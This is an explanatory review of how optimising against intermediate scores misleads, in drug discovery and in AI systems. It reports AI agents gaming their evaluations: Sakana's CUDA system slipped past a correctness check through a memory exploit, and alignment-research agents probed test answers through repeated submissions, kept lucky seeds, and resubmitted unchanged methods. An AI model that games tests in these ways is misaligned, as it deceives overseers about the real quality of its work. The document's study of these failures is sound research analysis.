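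Researchers can also change one feature of a proposal and hold the rest fixed, which investigators can't do with a patient's surrogate reading. A chemist can often make a molecule with and without a greasy group, much as Xu and colleagues did with their one-atom changes, and compare the binding and toxicity of the two versions.

### A check for each failure

To look for failure A, researchers can intervene on the signal alone by running the assay without the target protein or by adding compounds known to produce false readings. If the reading still rises, the generator can earn rewards for molecules that don't bind the target. Cutts and colleagues measured how well each strand stuck to the bare magnetic beads that normally held the protein, and correcting for this removed 36% to 55% of the apparent hits. A second assay that detects binding by a different method also helps, since a compound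 that produces a false reading by scattering light is unlikely to affect a test that doesn't use light. Software can flag suspicious molecules more cheaply, but *Choose and Use Your Chemical Probe Wisely to Explore Cancer Biology* warns that it may wrongly flag some classes of compound. Testing known nuisance compounds reveals only known kinds of interference, so researchers also need to repeat the checks on the generator's latest high-scoring molecules.

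A second binding assay would not reveal failure B, because a molecule that binds well but never reaches its target would pass both. Researchers can check for it by measuring several pathways, such as absorption, breakdown in the liver, entry into cells and activity in other parts of the disease. Scannell and Bosley found that an additional test helps most when it predicts the outcome but correlates little with the tests already in use. A test that mostly duplicates an earlier one and predicts the outcome poorly can make decisions worse. But few candidates do well on several independent tests, so researchers who use them have to screen many more.

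*Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026), which concerns experiments on digital platforms, finds that combining many short-term measures works better than keeping only those most correlated with the long-term outcome. The method assumes that the treatment affects that outcome only through the hidden factors behind the measures. It can therefore help with failure B but would miss a harm that none of the measures reflects.

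Detecting failure C requires testing a random sample of rejected proposals in a way that does not depend on binding, such as treating infected animals, which is how researchers discovered that Prontosil worked. This is expensive, and a small sample can miss many working compounds. If none of 300 randomly chosen rejects works, the true share is probably below 1%, but that could still leave almost 100 working compounds undiscovered among 10,000 rejects.

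A sample of the generator's rejects also won't include any type of molecule that the generator has learned to stop proposing. To sample those types, researchers would need to use an earlier version of the generator or reserve a share of proposals that the reward does not influence.

For failure D, researchers need to test for harm separately, for example by measuring whether a molecule binds to unrelated proteins or blocks hERG, a heart channel whose blockage can cause dangerous rhythms. Even an incomplete test can help a lot. In the model, a unit of greasiness adds one point to the score and causes three units of toxicity. If a test detected a third of that toxicity and researchers subtracted it from the score, the added point would be canceled and the score would depend only on fit. The best of 100 proposals would then have an expected outcome of +2.5 instead of −1.8.

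That result assumes the test continues to detect the same share of the harm. Once the harm test is part of the reward, it becomes another intermediate signal, and the generator may learn to produce molecules that are toxic in ways the test does not cover. Researchers can guard against this by keeping at least one different test of harm out of training and using it only to check the proposals they intend to pursue.

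## AI systems that generated ideas against an intermediate measure

A score can mislead because of a measurement flaw or a causal gap. A measurement flaw is an error in the score itself, like the false signals in binding assays. In a causal gap, the score is correct but what it measures does not cause the outcome, as with HDL cholesterol.

Researchers can often distinguish a measurement flaw from a causal gap by repeating the measurement more carefully. If the high score disappears, it came from a measurement flaw. If the score remains high and the outcome still doesn't follow, there is a causal gap. AI systems that generate ideas have had both problems, although in some cases a high intermediate score was followed by the intended outcome.

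### Fast programs that skipped the work

A kernel is a small program that runs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics chip. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, but few engineers can write them well. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) described a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI in which language models translate operations from PyTorch, a standard programming library for AI, into kernels. A test program checks that each kernel's output matches PyTorch's and measures its speed. The system then gives the models up to five correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, and has them try to write a faster one.

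The intermediate measure was the speed-up on KernelBench, a set of 250 test operations. The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of them, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those. A few kernels appeared to run at least 50 times as fast. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana acknowledged a problem within days of the announcement, after outside analysts failed to verify the speed-ups. The company said its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

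Later that year, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such loopholes can inflate results. A newer version of the system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench operations, but only 1.49 times without the operations known to be flawed. In some of the flawed operations, the correct outputs were so small that a wrong answer could fall within the permitted error. Fake speed-ups reached 50 to 120 times. Three fake speed-ups of 100 times would raise the average over 200 operations by about 1.5 but hardly change the median, so the median in the original announcement was probably less inflated than its largest speed-ups.

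This is the clearest AI example of failure A. The kernels changed the recorded speed without doing the real operation any faster. There is little doubt about the cause because researchers could see what the code did.

Other kernels pass the test legitimately but are of little use in practice. KernelBench tests each operation on a single input configuration, so a kernel can be correct and fast for inputs of that size and fail for others. This is a measurement flaw if the score is meant to measure speed in general, but a causal gap if it is meant to measure only speed on the tested input, which it does accurately.

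*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) compares the scores that AI agents could see with their scores on hidden tasks meant to represent real use. In 73.8% of kernel optimisations, the visible score improved but the hidden one did not. The figure was 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems. The share of such cases rose from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100. The study calls all of them reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving its purpose. But the percentages include both exploits that looked deliberate and genuine attempts that did not generalise, so they don't show how common each was.

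Selecting on a score can also reduce cheating. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents repeatedly rewrote the software that directs their own work, and versions with better benchmark grades were kept. Later versions cheated less often than earlier ones on 38 kernel tests, a type of task not in the benchmark, possibly because the grade used for selection was separate from the feedback agents saw as they worked, so an agent gained nothing by gaming that feedback. The experiment did not identify which rewrites reduced the cheating.

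### Molecules chosen by a predicted score

Drug researchers had noticed a similar problem some years earlier. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Philipp Renz and colleagues rewarded generators for molecules that a statistical model predicted would act on a chosen protein. To see whether the generators were exploiting quirks of that model, the researchers trained two more, one on the same data with a different random seed and one on a separate half of the data. A molecule that is likely to work should score high on all three. As optimization continued, the rewarded model's score rose, but the other two scores lagged behind and sometimes fell.

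*Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) offers a simpler explanation than exploitation. The models' scores already differed on ordinary molecules that none of the models had seen, and on close variants of those molecules. For the protein EGFR, the molecules that the rewarded model scored highest (0.5 to 0.6) scored below 0.2 on the model trained on the other half of the data. Selecting the rewarded model's highest-scoring molecules would therefore have produced a gap even without a generator. The datasets contained only 40 to 140 active molecules each, too few for the models to make consistent predictions about which molecules are active.

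Langevin and colleagues then repeated the experiment with models that agreed on ordinary molecules, and the gap largely disappeared. The original gap was therefore mainly a measurement flaw, in that the score estimated activity poorly. Langevin and colleagues do not rule out that the original generators also exploited quirks. Some molecules in the corrected experiment were still unsuitable as drugs, even though all the models scored them similarly. Neither study tested the molecules in a laboratory, so neither could have found a causal gap.

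Many generators now receive their reward from a docking program, which estimates how tightly a molecule would fit a protein. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) describes a generator rewarded only for its molecules' docking scores. The best-scoring molecules were greasy, so at least one real generator has learned to exploit the feature that represented failure D in the earlier selection model. But the researchers expected this result and ran the experiment only once to illustrate it. They did not measure toxicity, and the docking program may have overestimated how well the greasy molecules bind.

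The evidence from newer generators is more reassuring. *PMO-Dock* (2026) inspected molecules from several generators and found no unrealistic structures. For tasks that rewarded binding to one protein but not another, it ran each docking calculation three times, because a single run can miss a way for the molecule to bind, making it look more selective than it is. However, inspection catches only the crudest exploits, since a molecule can look sensible to a chemist and still have a wrong docking score.

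Laboratory tests provide better evidence, and some molecules generated using an intermediate signal have done well in them. The review *Generative AI in structure-based drug discovery* describes a generator that proposed molecules for the adenosine A2A receptor, a protein on the surface of cells. Chemists made nine of them, and eight bound to the receptor, three strongly. In another project, a generator modified a known inhibitor of the enzyme CDK2, and chemists made six new versions with improved activity.

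These successes may not be typical. The review calls such tests exceptions, and researchers are more likely to publish a test that worked. Cost is one obstacle to testing. *Phenotypic AI-based design of cell-specific small molecule cytotoxics* reports buying 15 of the generated molecules from suppliers' catalogues and searching for close substitutes for others, because making dozens of new molecules was unaffordable. Testing a substitute gives only indirect evidence about the generated molecule.

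The field's term for something close to a causal gap is "surrogate misalignment", which *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* defines as a mismatch between the score a generator maximises and the true biological goal. The paper lists it among the persistent problems of molecular design. The concern is reasonable, but confirming that good binding failed to help patients would require clinical trials, and most generators have not even been tested in a laboratory.

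### Research ideas that experts rated before trying them

Rating a research idea takes much less work than carrying it out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether experts' ratings of ideas predict how the projects turn out. The study randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out an idea from either a human expert or an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ideas were about language models, on topics such as bias and factual accuracy. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

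The intermediate measure was the experts' rating of the idea, and the later check was the rating of the finished project. Both used a scale from 1 to 10.

| Rating | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

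After execution, the ratings of AI ideas fell significantly more than those of human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas then scored higher on every measure, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the early ratings overstated the merits of the AI ideas, though only weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse than the human ones. Careless work on the AI ideas is unlikely to explain their larger drop, because reviewers gave both groups almost the same marks for code quality and for following the original idea.

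The early ratings also predicted the later ratings of individual ideas poorly. The correlation was weak in most cases and negative for excitement about AI ideas.

Failure A may fit best. A language model can write a proposal that sounds impressive, which would raise the rating without improving the idea. Failure B is also possible, since a project's success depends on things a rating may not capture, such as whether the method beats strong alternatives. Si and colleagues found that reviewers considered more factors once they could see the experiments, which exposed weaknesses they had missed. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

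Si and colleagues also did not train a generator on the ratings, so they tested how good the signal was but not what would happen if a system optimised for it. Training on these ratings would probably widen the gap, as it did in the selection model. The size of the gap may also have changed, since models much stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet now exist.

### Ideas rewarded for experimental results

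A system that runs each experiment automatically no longer has to rely on an expert's guess. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a system that did this on two tasks. In one, the system proposed better ways to train a small language model from scratch, and the reward depended on the model's prediction error after 25 minutes of training. In the other, it proposed better ways to teach an existing model mathematics, and the reward was the share of test problems the model then solved.

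The researchers first used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a generator to produce more ideas like those that earned high rewards. The average reward rose on both tasks. In mathematics, average accuracy rose from 25% to 34% over 40 rounds of training. Both figures are below the unmodified method's 48%, partly because an idea counted as zero if its code failed to run. The best idea in each round did not clearly improve on either task.

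Meanwhile, the generator's ideas became much less varied. At the start of the language-model task, 51 of 128 ideas involved one of two simple changes, either replacing one standard component with another or averaging versions of the model saved during training. After 68 rounds, the number had risen to 119 of 128.

Reinforcement learning favoured safe ideas because it rewards a good average, while a scientist usually wants one excellent result. Suppose a simple idea always runs and scores 0.5, while an ambitious idea scores 0.7 but fails to run half the time. The ambitious idea has an average reward of 0.35, so training would favour the simple one, even though a batch of ambitious ideas would almost certainly contain a better result. In the real experiment, ideas that followed longer reasoning more often failed to run, and the generator learned to reason less.

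This resembles failure C, because a score of zero means that the program that wrote the code failed, and the idea itself may have been good. The researchers say that many promising ideas failed for this reason, but they did not implement them another way, so it is uncertain how many would have worked. Part of the problem would remain even if every score were correct, because rewarding the average would discourage risky ideas.

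*REI* (2026) found a similar loss of variety in a generator that proposed improvements to systems that recommend products or videos. Its reward was an offline metric, a score calculated from stored data rather than live users. Changing the formula that a recommender is trained to minimise often improves this metric quickly. A richer model of each user's several interests may bring smaller gains at first and larger ones later, so a generator rewarded for immediate gains learns to avoid it. That would be failure C caused by timing, but the later gains, though plausible, were not measured.

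Evolutionary search made better use of the same experimental results. The researchers left the language model unchanged, showed it earlier ideas with their scores, and asked it for both variants of the successful ideas and completely different ones. Within ten rounds, the best idea on the mathematics task reached 69.4% accuracy, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that set the same problem. The best idea was chosen by this same accuracy, so the figure is probably a little too high.

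The language-model task included a modest downstream check. The search had optimised for low error after a fixed 25 minutes. The researchers then measured how long the best recipe it found took to reach a target error under the conditions of a public speed contest. It took 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the original recipe and 2.1 for the best human recipe. The improvement therefore carried over to a closely related goal, but the researchers did not test whether either winning idea would help larger models or work on other data.

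### Automated alignment researchers

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. One problem is how people could supervise an AI system more capable than they are. Researchers study this by having a weak model teach a stronger one, hoping the strong model will outperform its teacher. They score a method by the "performance gap recovered", where 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

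In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. After 800 hours of combined work, their best method scored 0.97 on a dataset of chat responses. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of adjusting existing methods.

The agents also exploited flaws in the scoring in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers as often as they liked, so an agent could find the correct answer to a test question by changing its own answer and seeing whether the score went up. Some agents trained many copies of a model with different random seeds and kept the luckiest. On a mathematics dataset, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak teacher altogether.

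Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that the team detected and disqualified such entries. But the agents had unlimited submissions and could keep adjusting their methods to the test data, so 0.97 may be somewhat too high. Tests on other data are more informative. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human result. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding.

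The team then tried one method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the range of chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 therefore seems not to have been tested at that scale.

The method uses the strong model's existing preferences between answers to correct the weak teacher's mistakes, but on the company's data those preferences were too weak to help. This looks like a causal gap, because the original score could be accurate and the method still useless in a setting that lacks the feature it relies on. None of the four diagrams fits this case well, since the link between signal and outcome exists in one setting and is missing in another. The evidence is also thin, because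 Wen and colleagues tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences and suspect a better one might have worked.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) was a more successful follow-up. It used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small models. For each behaviour, the intermediate signal was the geometric mean of scores on three to five standard tests, which falls to zero if any one score fails to improve. The agents never saw the test questions. A method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero.

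The gains carried over to several downstream checks. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the result on a hidden benchmark that the agents had not optimised. The methods chosen for further tests worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and improved behaviour in almost all of the multi-turn conversations designed to provoke misconduct. Those conversations are the test least affected by selection, because the researchers had used the hidden benchmark to choose those methods.

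Cheating occurred here too, in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. Chen and colleagues reported none of the 39 as a success.

Using several benchmarks probably helped these gains carry over, whereas the earlier method failed on Claude Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues found that optimising for only one benchmark did not produce a result that generalised. But the tasks also differed, and the follow-up used much smaller models and downstream checks for the same behaviour that the benchmarks measured. Benchmarks and staged conversations are still stand-ins for behaviour in real use, and the researchers did not test whether the improvements would last through further training on other tasks.

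In a separate trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the staged conversations, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent had optimised for those same conversations, so the result shows that it could raise a large model's score on them but does not separately test the outcome.

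### Which failures researchers have observed in AI systems

The evidence is strongest for failure A caused by a measurement flaw. For the other failures, researchers have usually observed part of the mechanism and inferred the rest.

| Failure | Closest AI example | What researchers observed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, measurement flaw | AI CUDA Engineer | Kernels earned credit while avoiding the correctness check | How far this inflated the first results |
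| A, causal gap | Experts' ratings of AI ideas | Ratings fell sharply after execution | Whether persuasive writing had raised them |
| B | Alignment methods optimised for one benchmark | The improvement did not generalise | Whether other causes of the behaviour continued |
| C | Ideas whose code failed to run | The generator came to favour simple ideas | How many of the abandoned ideas would have worked |
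| D | Alignment methods that reduced general ability | The evaluator rejected them | How much harm they would have done in use |

The follow-up by Chen and colleagues provides the example of failure D. As a safeguard, their evaluator also tested each trained model on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, and rejected any method that made the model significantly worse on one of these tests. Some ideas from human researchers improved the safety score but failed this check. A benchmark for deception can't detect that a model has become worse at mathematics, just as a count of extra heartbeats could not detect that flecainide was causing fatal rhythms.

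In drug discovery, the case for failures B, C and D still rests mostly on an analogy with earlier drugs. Chemists have seen generators favour greasy molecules, but the claim that such molecules would harm patients comes from experience with molecules that people designed. The analogy is strong here, because there is no reason to think the body would treat a molecule differently if an AI system proposed it. It is less certain how often a trained generator would produce such molecules if its reward included tests of absorption and toxicity.

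Failure C would be the easiest to test directly, by having people carry out a random sample of the ideas that scored zero because their code did not run. Si and colleagues paid their participants $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 for a typical project, so testing 50 ideas would cost roughly $135,000 before computing costs. A more capable coding agent could do much of this work for less. If several of the 50 ideas beat the generator's best result, that would show that good ideas had been scored zero.
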